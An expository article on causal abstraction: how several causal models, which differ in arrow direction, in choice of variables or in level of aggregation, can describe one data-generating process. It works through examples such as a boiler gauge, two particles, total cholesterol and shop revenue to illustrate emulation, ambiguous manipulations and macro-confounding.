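# Causal Abstraction: How Several Causal Models Can Validly Describe One Data-Generating Process

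## Causal models, interventions and learned representations

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model of a system agrees with a more detailed one about the effects of acting on that system. A causal model describes mathematically how some quantities depend on others and includes a rule for working out what follows if someone intervenes to change one of them. A system usually has several causal models. For example, a litre of gas contains roughly 10²² molecules, and a physicist could in principle describe heating the gas as a change in the motion of every molecule. In practice, temperature and pressure are enough. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) open *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* with this example and require any such pair of models to agree in their predictions about interventions.

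The same issue arises with images, where it has become a practical problem for machine learning. Suppose a camera films a finger that moves and a cube that falls as a result. The computer receives each frame as a grid of pixel values, but a person would describe the scene by a few quantities, such as the positions of the finger and the cube. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) use a scene of this kind in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* to show that one movement changes two positions but a great many pixels, and that a change of lighting or camera angle can alter every pixel at once. Other descriptions are possible too, because one can treat an object as a single entity or break it into parts with their own properties.

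The pixel description has causal uses too. Someone can edit a picture's pixels and check whether viewers then behave differently, and Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) base their definition of a "visual cause" on such manipulations in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. They also caution that pixels constitute the shapes in an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. So the pixel description and the object description are two accounts of one thing.

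A neural network trained on such images converts each one into a short list of numbers, which researchers want to represent causally meaningful quantities. If pixels, parts and whole objects can all serve as the variables of a causal model, researchers have to choose which of them the numbers should represent. They have usually chosen the "true" variables, meaning those that generated the data, and assumed that there is only one such set.

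### Structural causal models and causal Bayesian networks

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, define a structural causal model by two ingredients. The first is an equation for each variable, of the form

z_i := f_i(parents of z_i, n_i),

where the parents are the variable's direct causes and n_i is a noise term that stands for every influence the model leaves out. The second is a probability distribution over the noise terms. An arrow from each parent to each child turns the equations into a graph, which most authors require to be acyclic: no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Draw the noise at random, solve the equations, and the result is a joint distribution over all the variables. This is the observational distribution, which describes the system when nobody interferes with it.

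A causal Bayesian network carries slightly less information. It keeps the acyclic graph but has, in place of each equation, only the conditional distribution of a variable given its parents. Multiplied together, these give the joint distribution:

p(z) = ∏ p(z_i | parents of z_i).

The factorisation by itself is not causal. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Machine Learning* that a graph in which slippery pavements cause rain can fit the records of weather and pavements as well as one in which rain causes slippery pavements, and that either graph is adequate for purely statistical purposes. A second rule makes the network causal: an intervention on some of the variables replaces their conditional distributions with new ones and leaves every other factor unchanged. The same rule applies to structural causal models, with equations in place of factors. Either formalism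 can be used to predict the effects of interventions, but counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug, require the noise terms of a structural causal model.

### Conditioning and intervening

Kaddour and colleagues' example of an espresso machine shows why the second rule matters. The boiler has pressure A, and a gauge displays reading B. Someone who sees a high reading should infer that the pressure is high, but someone who breaks the gauge and jams the needle at a high reading neither learns anything about the pressure nor changes it.

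For example, let the pressure's deviation from its normal level, A, follow the normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1. The gauge reading is B := A + n, where n is independent noise that also follows N(0, 1). B then has variance 2, and the covariance of A and B is 1. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses this same joint distribution. When the gauge happens to read 5, the pressure follows N(2.5, 0.5), since on average half of an unusual reading is noise. The intervention do(B = 5), where "do" marks a value that somebody sets, instead replaces the factor p(b | a) with a distribution that has all its weight on 5. The factor p(a) stays the same, so the pressure still follows N(0, 1).

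The arrow can also be reversed, so that B follows N(0, 2) and A := B/2 + m, where m follows N(0, 0.5). The joint distribution of A and B is the same as before, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two models, which differ only in their predictions about interventions.

| | Pressure drives gauge (A → B) | Gauge drives pressure (B → A) |
|---|---|---|
| Observe B = 5 | A follows N(2.5, 0.5) | A follows N(2.5, 0.5) |
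| do(B = 5) | A follows N(0, 1) | A follows N(2.5, 0.5) |
| Observe A = 5 | B follows N(5, 1) | B follows N(5, 1) |
| do(A = 5) | B follows N(5, 1) | B follows N(0, 2) |

Conditioning can also give the wrong size for a real effect when a third variable influences both cause and outcome. In an example from Weichwald and Peters, z₂ is pure noise, z₁ := z₂ + n₁ and z₃ := z₁ + 5z₂ + n₃, with every noise term standard normal. The joint distribution factorises as p(z₂) p(z₁ | z₂) p(z₃ | z₁, z₂). Among cases where z₁ equals a, the average of z₃ is 3.5a. Setting z₁ to a replaces the factor p(z₁ | z₂), and the average of z₃ becomes a. The extra 2.5a under conditioning comes from z₂, which contributes to both z₁ and z₃.

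The assumption that the other factors stay the same when one changes is empirical and could be false. Schölkopf and colleagues defend it with an example about weather stations. The distribution of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the way temperature depends on altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the physics is. In the product p(altitude) p(temperature | altitude), the second factor therefore carries over from one country to the other, whereas neither factor of p(temperature) p(altitude | temperature) does. They generalize from such cases to the hypothesis that small changes in a system usually affect only a few of its causal factors. Whether this holds depends on the choice of variables, because the moving finger is a small change if the variables are positions but a large one if they are pixels.

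### Kinds of intervention

Jamming the needle is a hard intervention because it removes the reading's dependence on the pressure. If a mechanic instead recalibrates the gauge so that B := A/2 + n, the intervention is soft, because the reading still depends on the pressure, though more weakly. The covariance falls from 1 to 0.5 and the variance of B from 2 to 1.25, while A keeps its distribution. Usage varies slightly. Schölkopf and colleagues reserve "hard" or "perfect" for fixing a variable at a constant. Jørgensen and colleagues call an intervention perfect whenever the variable's new distribution is the same for all values of its parents, so making the needle move at random, regardless of the pressure, would qualify.

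Soft interventions are common in laboratories. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of RNA interference and CRISPR-mediated gene activation, which change how a gene behaves without removing the influence of its causes.

Both changes to the gauge are single-variable interventions, since each replaces one factor. If a regulator also holds the boiler at A = 1 while the needle sits at 5, the intervention is multi-variable, and the pressure no longer follows N(0, 1). Ng and colleagues argue that real-world changes often shift several mechanisms at once. They add that a researcher who does not yet know the variables can seldom tell which of them a change has affected.

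A model also needs a list of the interventions it covers, and Rubenstein and colleagues include that list in their definition. Their example is a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on half the time and daylight comes in half the time, all independently. The room is light if at least one source is working, which happens with probability 7/8. People can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch or hang a curtain, so the list includes removing bulbs but not blocking the window. Removing one bulb lowers the probability of light to 3/4, and removing both lowers it to 1/2. A short list leaves a model with fewer predictions to get right, so a coarse model can more easily agree with a detailed one. The formal conditions for abstraction depend heavily on this fact.

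### Data-generating processes and representations

Everything so far describes models, but we also need to describe the system, preferably without assuming a model. Much of machine learning does not describe the system separately. Kaddour and colleagues, for example, define causal machine learning as the set of methods that formalise the data-generating process as a causal model. Under this convention, the system already has its own variables, and the only remaining task is to find them.

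Jørgensen and colleagues assume much less. Their data-generating process consists of a set of actions, including leaving the system alone, and a probability distribution over measured features X = (X₁, …, X_m) for each action. For the espresso machine, the features might be the pixels of a photograph, and the other actions might include jamming the needle, turning up the heater, or turning up the heater and swapping the gauge. The definition contains no graph or equations and doesn't specify which quantities are worth modelling. It also doesn't specify which action corresponds to which intervention in a model, so somebody has to supply that matching before the model makes any testable prediction.

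A representation is a list of quantities computed from the features, Z = h(X). The function h could be a trained network that estimates the pressure and the gauge reading from the photograph, or it could simply average the brightness. Each action gives a distribution over X and therefore one over Z, so we can ask whether a causal model with variables Z predicts those distributions correctly.

A representation can predict well without showing what an intervention would do. Chalupka and colleagues constructed an example with black-and-white images and a yes-or-no behaviour. A hidden factor puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar in the image directly makes the behaviour more likely. The two bars correlate equally strongly with the behaviour, so a network trained only to predict it would benefit from using both. However, only painting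 in a horizontal bar changes the probability of the behaviour.

Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, instead starts with raw data and looks for the causal variables behind it. It assumes that a mixing function f turns latent variables Z, which are causally related but not directly measured, into the measured data X, so that X = f(Z). For the falling cube, Z would hold positions, colours and lighting, and f would be the process that turns the scene into an image. In the version of the task that Ng and colleagues state, f and Z are both unknown, the causal mechanisms may differ between environments while the graph stays the same, and the aim is to recover the latent variables and their graph from samples of X. They also assume, as is common, that f is smooth and reversible, so the data preserve every detail of the latent state.

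If f has an inverse, then Z = f⁻¹(X), so the latent variables are a representation, one function of the pixels among many. Let k be any other invertible function and put Z′ = k(Z). The same images arise from Z′ through the mixing function f ∘ k⁻¹. For instance, Z could be the positions of the finger and the cube, and Z′ the position of the finger and the gap between the two. The original pair cannot be identified from the pixels alone, so preferring one pair requires further assumptions, typically about the form of the latent causal model or about how its mechanisms change between environments.

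### Origins of the theory

The theory began with doubts about summary variables. In 2004 Spirtes and Scheines showed in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that setting total cholesterol to a given level can raise or lower the risk of heart disease, depending on the kind of cholesterol that makes up the total. Chalupka and colleagues then asked how to build good macro-variables out of pixels, and continued this work in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015). Rubenstein and colleagues formally defined agreement between models in 2017. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) because it admitted pairs of models with significant differences. In 2021 Schölkopf and colleagues set out causal representation learning as a research programme, which remains distinct from causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*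 (2025) studies high-level variables built from groups of low-level ones and makes no claim about how to disentangle the data. Causal representation learning has to discover its high-level variables in data where several of them may jointly account for a single image.

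## Why one process admits several causal models

A single data-generating process can have several causal models, which can differ in three ways. Two models may share the same variables and fit the same observational data but predict different experimental results. They may describe the same state with different variables, as when one uses the positions of a finger and a cube and the other uses the finger's position and the gap between them. Or one model may summarise what the other describes in detail, as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Experiments can often settle the direction of a causal arrow, but they help much less with the choice of variables, and even an arrow's direction can depend on which actions are available.

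### Same variables, different arrows

The two models of the boiler and its gauge have the same joint distribution, but jamming the needle distinguishes them. Weichwald and Peters call such models observationally equivalent, and call models interventionally equivalent if they also agree about interventions. Models can also agree about some interventions but not others. In their three-variable example, z₂ affects z₁ exactly as the pressure affects the gauge reading, and z₁ and z₂ both affect z₃. One can reverse the arrow between z₁ and z₂ without changing the joint distribution. The original and reversed models disagree about interventions on z₁ or z₂ but agree completely about interventions on z₃, so experiments that manipulate only z₃ cannot show which model is right.

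Passively observed data can rule out some causal models. Suppose X and Z are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of Y. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all fit this pattern, but X → Y ← Z does not, because it implies that X and Z are uncorrelated. Distinguishing the remaining models requires experiments. If hidden variables are possible, distinguishing the causal structures over d variables can take as many as d experiments, each with a known target. Many of those experiments are infeasible in neuroscience. Weichwald and Peters imagine a study in which alcohol slows several brain regions, two of which remain correlated after every available adjustment. Randomising the alcohol doesn't reveal whether the first region drives the second, the second drives the first, or something unmeasured drives both.

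### Emulation

What if the researcher knows the result of every available action? Jørgensen and colleagues show that this is still not enough to single out a model, unless something restricts how actions correspond to interventions. They say that a causal Bayesian network and a set of its interventions *emulate* a representation Z if two conditions hold. The network's observational distribution must equal the distribution of Z when people leave the system alone. And there must be a function g, the "link", that pairs every other action a with an intervention g(a) in the network such that

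distribution of Z under a = distribution in the network under g(a).

The definition doesn't require the pairing to look natural. A researcher may choose g after seeing the results, and g(a) may replace the conditional distributions of several or all variables.

Under one mild condition, some network emulates any representation. Put the variables in an arbitrary order and draw an arrow from each one to all those after it. This graph is complete, meaning that every pair of variables has an arrow, and it rules out no joint distribution, because the factorisation

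p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) ⋯ p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

holds for every one. Take the factors from the passive data. Then, for each action, work out the same factors from the distribution that the action produces, and let g(a) be the intervention that swaps every old factor for its new counterpart. The product of the new factors is the distribution under the action. The condition is that every action changes the distribution of Z. Jørgensen and colleagues need it only because they do not count a replacement that leaves the distribution as it was as an intervention.

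The order of the variables was arbitrary, so the construction gives a different network for each order. Two variables give two networks, three give six, and five give 120.

Such networks differ in how many factors an action changes. Suppose that turning up the boiler's heater moves the pressure A from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), while the gauge still reads B = A + n. In the network A → B, this action replaces only the factor p(a). In the network B → A, it replaces both p(b), which changes from N(0, 2) to N(1, 2), and p(a | b), which changes from N(b/2, 0.5) to N(b/2 + 0.5, 0.5). Both networks emulate the boiler, but only A → B does so with a single-variable intervention. A natural rule would be to prefer the direction that needs fewer changes.

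### A reversed arrow that fits every action

Jørgensen and colleagues constructed a case with two binary variables in which that rule reverses the original arrow. In the first model, Z₁ → Z₂, Z₁ equals 1 with probability 0.5, and Z₂ equals 1 with probability 0.6 if Z₁ = 1 and 0.4 if Z₁ = 0. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) therefore each have probability 0.3, and the other two each have 0.2. Because this joint distribution is symmetric, a second model, Z₂ → Z₁, with the same numbers and the roles exchanged, fits the passive data equally well.

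Four actions are available. The table gives the distribution each one produces and the intervention that each model needs to reproduce it.

| Result of the action | Intervention if Z₁ → Z₂ | Intervention if Z₂ → Z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Z₂ is always 1; Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.6 | Fix Z₂ at 1 and give Z₁ probability 0.6 | do(Z₂ = 1) |
| Z₂ is always 0; Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.4 | Fix Z₂ at 0 and give Z₁ probability 0.4 | do(Z₂ = 0) |
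| Z₁ is always 1; Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 | Fix Z₁ at 1 and give Z₂ probability 0.5 | do(Z₁ = 1) |
| Z₁ is always 0; Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 | Fix Z₁ at 0 and give Z₂ probability 0.5 | do(Z₁ = 0) |

In the top row, the action makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.6. If Z₁ causes Z₂, fixing Z₂ should leave that probability at 0.5, so this model fits only if the action also changed Z₁. If Z₂ causes Z₁, the model predicts exactly 0.6 for do(Z₂ = 1). In the third row, if Z₁ causes Z₂, fixing Z₁ at 1 should make Z₂ equal 1 with probability 0.6, but the action gives 0.5. The reversed model predicts 0.5, because it has no arrow from Z₁ to Z₂.

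Both models emulate the representation, but they differ once a researcher counts any action that fixes Z₂ at 1 as do(Z₂ = 1). The model Z₁ → Z₂ then makes a false prediction, while Z₂ → Z₁ makes only true ones, even though the example began with Z₁ → Z₂ and described every action as an intervention in that model. This result depends on the list of actions. If the list included a fifth action that fixes Z₂ at 1 and leaves Z₁ at 0.5, the reversed model would need a two-variable intervention too.

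### The fine-tuning objection

The interventions in the middle column look contrived. An action that fixes Z₂ at 1 must also move the probability that Z₁ = 1 from 0.5 to exactly 0.6, the proportion of cases with Z₁ = 1 among those with Z₂ = 1 in the passive data. If the action had produced 0.7, neither model could have explained it with one change. Jørgensen and colleagues call these interventions fine-tuned and cite earlier work, including a 2010 paper by Janzing and Schölkopf, which suggested that the absence of such tuning may be a fundamental property of causal models. This suggestion is based on the independence of mechanisms, the idea that each factor of a causal model represents a separate part of the world, so a change in one factor carries no information about the others.

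In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) use a ball track to explain why tuning should be rare. A child places a ball on a slope at position X, and light barriers at the bottom measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Mounting the barriers further along, where the ball has already slowed down, changes p(y | x) but not p(x). Changing p(y) without changing p(x | y) is much harder, because somebody would have to alter both the child's habits and the barriers in ways that match.

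They also prove that if p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed, p(y) and p(x | y) must both change. This holds when X and Y have the same finite number of values, every joint probability is positive, and the table of joint probabilities is invertible. The binary example meets these conditions. If the probability of Z₁ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the mechanism for Z₂ stays the same, the probability of Z₂ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.56, and the proportion with Z₁ = 1 among cases where Z₂ = 1 rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. The reversed model cannot represent this with a single change, so one ordinary action on the cause is enough to show the causal direction.

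The objection is a good reason not to expect such coincidences among uncoordinated actions, but it does not establish Z₁ → Z₂ as the right model. An analyst who sees only the passive data and the four results, and who applies the independence of mechanisms to them, will choose Z₂ → Z₁, because each action is one simple change in that model. The actions look tuned only to someone who already believes that Z₁ → Z₂ is the real mechanism, and emulation gives no reason to believe that. People also coordinate changes on purpose. For example, an operator who adjusts the boiler's heater whenever somebody touches the gauge produces the kind of matched change that is improbable under the principle. The independence of mechanisms is therefore a way to choose a model for a given set of actions, and a different set can lead to a different choice.

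### Different variables at the same level of detail

So far the competing models have shared their variables. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asks what happens when one replaces the variables with others that carry exactly the same information. His example is a pair of particles with positions P₁ and P₂ on a line. The positions are independent, each follows N(0, 1), and each particle stays where it is unless somebody moves it. Define two new variables:

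C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

C and D determine the positions, since P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. The laws for C and D are as simple as those for the positions, because they also keep their values unless somebody acts.

Let P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone gives C = 3 and D = 6, so this intervention changes one variable in the position model and two in the model with variables C and D. If we instead start from the original values and lower C to 4 while holding D at 8, the positions become 0 and 4, so both particles move. Changing a single variable in either model therefore changes both variables in the other.

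Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. The title alludes to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" seems contrived, but someone who grew up with it and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date in order to define "green". The causal version needs a little algebra. Write the model as x = Bx + e, where the matrix B holds the direct effects and e the noise. For any invertible matrix T, the variables y = Tx satisfy

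y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te,

which is again a system of linear equations with noise. The two matrices of effects have the same eigenvalues, so if the original system settles into an equilibrium, the translated one does too.

An experiment can favour one set of variables only if the researcher already knows which variable it acted on by itself. Someone who describes the system by positions would see moving one particle as an intervention on P₁ alone, while someone who uses C and D would see it as a joint intervention on both, whose size depends on the current state. Both would agree about where the particles end up. Eberhardt therefore considers what else might help choose between the sets, including a preference for simpler causal systems.

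Choosing the simpler description settles some cases. Spirtes takes a system with a single arrow, A → B, where B := 3A + noise, and rewrites it in terms of C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. At equilibrium the new equations form a loop, in which C depends on D and D depends on C. Most people would choose A and B. However, the same algebra in reverse turns a system that is simple in C and D into a loop in A and B. The rule therefore favors whichever description happens to be simple, and it doesn't help with the two particles, where both descriptions are simple.

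The noise is another clue. C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, although neither affects the other and the position model contains no hidden common cause. Eberhardt makes the general point in his slides, *Causal Macro Variables*, that arbitrary choices of variables imply correlated errors. A researcher could therefore insist on variables with independent noise. That would rule out C and D, but it would not single out the positions, because the sum P₁ + P₂ and the difference P₁ − P₂ are also independent when the positions follow N(0, 1). This requirement also assumes that there is no hidden common cause, which is often in doubt.

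The strongest argument for using the positions as the variables comes from physics. The particles are in different places, so changing C with D held fixed requires simultaneous, coordinated changes in both places, which no reliable mechanism could produce without a signal faster than light. Spirtes accepts that this may make the positions the right variables here, but doubts that the argument generalises. Inflation and gross domestic product do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do intelligence and personality. Many actions in medicine and policy have targets that nobody knows in advance, and a law or a drug could well act directly on some combination of the quantities people usually measure. Location also gives little guidance for pixels and latent variables, because several latent variables may affect the same pixels.

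Janzing and Garrido Mejia give a mechanical example of this problem. Someone turns knobs on the front of a device, and arms and hinges move behind a window. Four numbers describe the state completely, but different sets of four would work, such as two hinge angles and the coordinates of one hinge. The quantity a given knob controls depends on which set is chosen, even for an engineer who can see the whole mechanism.

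### Averages and the available actions

When models differ in detail, even the direction of causation can be open. Janzing and Garrido Mejia take four variables with two separate links: X₁ determines Y₁, through Y₁ := X₁, and Y₂ determines X₂, through X₂ := Y₂. The coarse model has two variables, the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. If nobody interferes the two averages are always equal, so passive data give no hint about direction. The available actions have these effects:

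| Action | Change in X̄ | Change in Ȳ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X₁ by 2 (Y₁ follows) | +1 | +1 |
| Raise Y₁ by 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise Y₂ by 2 (X₂ follows) | +1 | +1 |
| Raise X₂ by 2 | +1 | 0 |

An experimenter who can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that changes in X̄ carry over to Ȳ, but that Ȳ can change without affecting X̄, and concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ. An experimenter who can change only X₂ and Y₂ concludes that Ȳ causes X̄. Each coarse model correctly predicts the effects of every action its experimenter can take, and the two experimenters could agree on every detail of the four-variable model. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₁ would find no effect in either direction.

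If one person has access to all four variables, no single arrow between X̄ and Ȳ is valid, and the size of the effect is also undefined. To raise X̄ by 1, the two X's together must rise by 2. If a share s of that increase falls on X₁, Ȳ rises by s, which can be anything from 0 to 1, or more than 1 if X₂ falls while X₁ rises. Total cholesterol has the same problem, and in both cases it arises because the summary variable merges states with different effects.

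Janzing and Garrido Mejia respond by making the available actions part of the definition of causation. Given a set of "elementary" actions, they say that X causes Y if every action in the set either changes p(x) and preserves p(y | x), or changes p(y | x) and preserves p(x). Their test case is an urn of red and blue balls. A player may exchange a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove a red ball. Exchanges change the number of blue balls but keep the total fixed, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the number of red ones. By the definition, the blue count therefore causes the red count. If players could add and remove blue balls instead, the red count would cause the blue count, although the exchanges would be the same. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this dependence on other actions may be worrying, but see no way to avoid it when inspecting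 the mechanism doesn't determine the causal direction.

For larger graphs, the definition requires every variable to have at least one action that changes its mechanism and no other. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this rules out useful models. In their example, a third factor W influences both a treatment and its outcome. If doctors can change only who receives the treatment, no action alters W or the way the outcome depends on its causes, so the graph fails the definition. But doctors can use the model to predict the results of a new treatment policy because these parts stay the same. Jørgensen and colleagues' own framework allows variables that nobody can act on.

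A coarser model can be consistent with a finer one. Eberhardt's slides describe a method, developed with Chalupka and Perona, that merges detailed states only if they have the same effect. The two-bar example has four possible images, and in passive data the probability of a given response is different for each: 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. When somebody paints the images, the probability is either 0.17 or 0.83, depending on the horizontal bar. A yes-or-no variable for that bar therefore keeps everything relevant to how the image affects the response. Eberhardt calls this a privileged level of aggregation because it loses no causal information and makes no unnecessary distinctions. But it is privileged only relative to a chosen effect. If a second behaviour depended on the vertical bar, the same four images would need a different grouping.

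### Limits of non-uniqueness

Even so, causal models are not all equally good. Emulation is easy because the researcher may match actions to interventions after seeing the results, but a model used this way predicts nothing. If an interpretation fixes the matching beforehand, the model makes predictions that can be wrong, such as the prediction of 0.5 from Z₁ → Z₂. Leaving out an arrow also makes a claim that can be wrong. A graph with no arrow between pressure and gauge reading implies that the two are independent, which the passive data already contradict.

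Some graphs also imply interventions that nobody could carry out. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider a graph in which a person's decision causes the number of hours they spend each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The graph implies that one could set each quantity independently, for instance at seven hours each, but the four must add up to 24.

A set of variables may have no valid model at all. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under one natural interpretation, a causal arrow in either direction between total cholesterol and heart disease gives false predictions. The number of valid models also depends on which interventions are possible. If no one can intervene on the system, every model that fits the observational data is valid.

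Models that pass these tests need not contradict each other. Someone who describes the particles by position and someone who uses C and D will predict the same outcome for any push, once each has translated the push into their own variables. They disagree about whether the push intervenes on one variable or two.

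## When a summary variable has no well-defined effect

A push on two particles can be translated from one set of variables into the other because each set determines the other. Total cholesterol doesn't determine the amounts of its components, however, so a change in the total doesn't correspond to a unique change in them. In the simplified account that causal theorists use, the components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, which prevents it. Raising total cholesterol can therefore cause or prevent heart disease, depending on which component is raised.

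Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous if setting its value leaves open the values of the underlying causes. In their example, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. In a population where 40% of people have high LDL and, independently, 20% have high HDL, about 61% of those with a medium total have heart disease. That figure depends on how many of them have high LDL and how many have high HDL, and a treatment that sets the total to medium could produce a very different mix.

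One could report both 0.8 and 0.1 as the effect of setting the total to medium, weight them by a prior probability for each combination, or decline to answer. Spirtes and Scheines argue that a single number would be misleading, but a randomised trial gives a single number. The drug in the trial changes LDL and HDL in its own proportions, and a doctor couldn't tell from the results that another drug with the same effect on the total might have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden differences of this kind may explain some of the disagreements between studies.

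An ambiguous manipulation of a summary variable can have a well-defined effect on one outcome and not on another. In a second version of the example, the risk is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, whatever its composition, so setting the total to medium always gives a risk of 0.3. But HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.2 if HDL is low and 0.9 if it is high, so the effect of the total on that disease still depends on the composition.

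Passive data also support fewer conclusions when manipulations may be ambiguous. In the first version of the example, suppose a researcher has measured only the total and the diseases. If she assumes that all manipulations are unambiguous, she will conclude that changing the total has no effect on this other disease. That is false, because raising the total through HDL makes the disease much more common. If she allows for ambiguity, she can't tell from these data whether changing the total affects the disease.

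### Total cholesterol in numbers

Jørgensen and colleagues use a continuous version of the example. LDL and HDL are independent deviations from normal levels, each following N(0, 1), and a heart-disease score HD follows N(2·LDL − HDL, 1). The total, TC = LDL + HDL, has variance 2, and its covariance with HD is 2 − 1 = 1. The slope of HD on TC in passive data is therefore 1/2. A model with the single arrow TC → HD, where

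TC follows N(0, 2) and HD given TC = t follows N(t/2, 11/2),

reproduces the passive distribution of the two variables exactly. It predicts that raising the mean total by 1 raises the mean score by 1/2.

The real change in the mean score depends on how the increase divides between LDL and HDL. If a share s of it is LDL and the rest is HDL, the mean score changes by 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1.

| How the total rises by 1 | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in mean HD |
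|---|---|---|---|
| Through LDL alone | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Through HDL alone | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Equally through both | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| LDL rises, HDL falls | +2 | −1 | +5 |

The model is right only for the equal split, because LDL and HDL have the same variance in the population, and so someone whose total is 1 above normal has, on average, half of the excess in each. If HDL had variance 3, only a quarter of the excess would be LDL on average, and the passive slope would be 2/4 − 3/4 = −1/4. A high total would then seem to protect the heart, even though the effects of LDL and HDL on it were unchanged.

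An experimenter could refute the model without knowing that LDL and HDL exist, because the total and the score are both measurable. After an action that raises LDL by 1, the total has mean 1 and the score has mean 2.

Reversing the arrow doesn't help. In the model HD → TC that fits the passive data, HD follows N(0, 6) and TC given HD = h follows N(h/6, 11/6). Suppose an action raises mean LDL by 1/2. HD then follows N(1, 6), as it would under an intervention that shifts HD by 1, so the model predicts a mean TC of 1/6, but the real mean is 1/2. A graph with no arrow also fails, because the two variables are correlated. If an action counts as an intervention on a variable whenever it gives that variable the intended new distribution, no causal Bayesian network over total cholesterol and heart disease correctly predicts both kinds of shift.

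### Natural experiments on aggregates

Where trials are impossible, economists and epidemiologists often use an instrumental variable, which shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. A well-known study used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) point out that treatments in such studies are often aggregates. Years of education combine many kinds of schooling, and gross domestic product and calorie intake also combine unlike things.

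They derive what the standard estimate measures when all relations are linear. Let the treatment be a weighted sum of components with weights α_j, let component j affect the outcome by β_j per unit, and let the instrument shift that component by δ_j. The estimate is then

Σ β_j δ_j / Σ α_j δ_j.

For cholesterol, both weights are 1, and the effects are 2 for LDL and −1 for HDL. A gene variant that raises only LDL gives an estimate of 2, and one that raises only HDL gives −1. A variant that raises LDL by 3 and lowers HDL by 2 gives (6 + 2)/(3 − 2) = 8. Each estimate is correct for its variant's change, but a diet that changes LDL and HDL in other proportions will have a different effect.

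Tsao and colleagues identify two conditions under which the estimate does give the effect of a policy. The first is that the components' effects are proportional to their weights, so the composition of the total does not affect the outcome. They consider this close to trivial because it assumes the problem away. The second is that the policy matches the instrument in how it changes the components, which they consider implausible in practice. A school reform, for example, would have to change each kind of education in much the same proportions as quarter of birth does. Because nobody has measured the components, we cannot tell from the data whether either condition holds.

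### Macro-confounding

In the cholesterol example, nothing influences both LDL and heart disease, or both HDL and heart disease. The model TC → HD therefore does not fail because of ordinary confounding, in which a hidden common cause distorts the passive slope.

The explanation is that one can write the equation for the score in several ways. With n for the noise,

HD = 2·TC − 3·HDL + n,

HD = −TC + 3·LDL + n,

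HD = (1/2)·TC + (3/2)·(LDL − HDL) + n.

All three equations are equivalent because TC = LDL + HDL. The first suits someone who changes the total while holding HDL fixed. It gives the total an effect of 2, and HDL looks like a confounder because it correlates with the total and also affects the score. The second suits someone who holds LDL fixed, and in it LDL looks like the confounder. In the third, the remaining term, LDL − HDL, is uncorrelated with the total, so there seems to be no confounding. Whether the relation between the total and the score is confounded therefore depends on how people change the total.

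Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) call this *macro-confounding* in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*. It occurs when the distribution of one summary given an observed value of another differs from its distribution when somebody sets the other to that value. Their example is two identical shops that each sell two products, whose sales vary independently. The owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold.

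Suppose the products cost £10 and £2, and their sales vary equally. In the records of both shops, each extra item goes with £6 more revenue. The first owner experiments by setting the total and choosing the split at random from the splits that usually occur at that total. Revenue rises by £6 per item, as in the records. The second owner leaves sales of the expensive product alone and advertises the cheap one until the total reaches its target. Revenue rises by only £2 per item, so this owner concludes that the records must have been confounded. Both experiments are sound, and the shops work in the same way.

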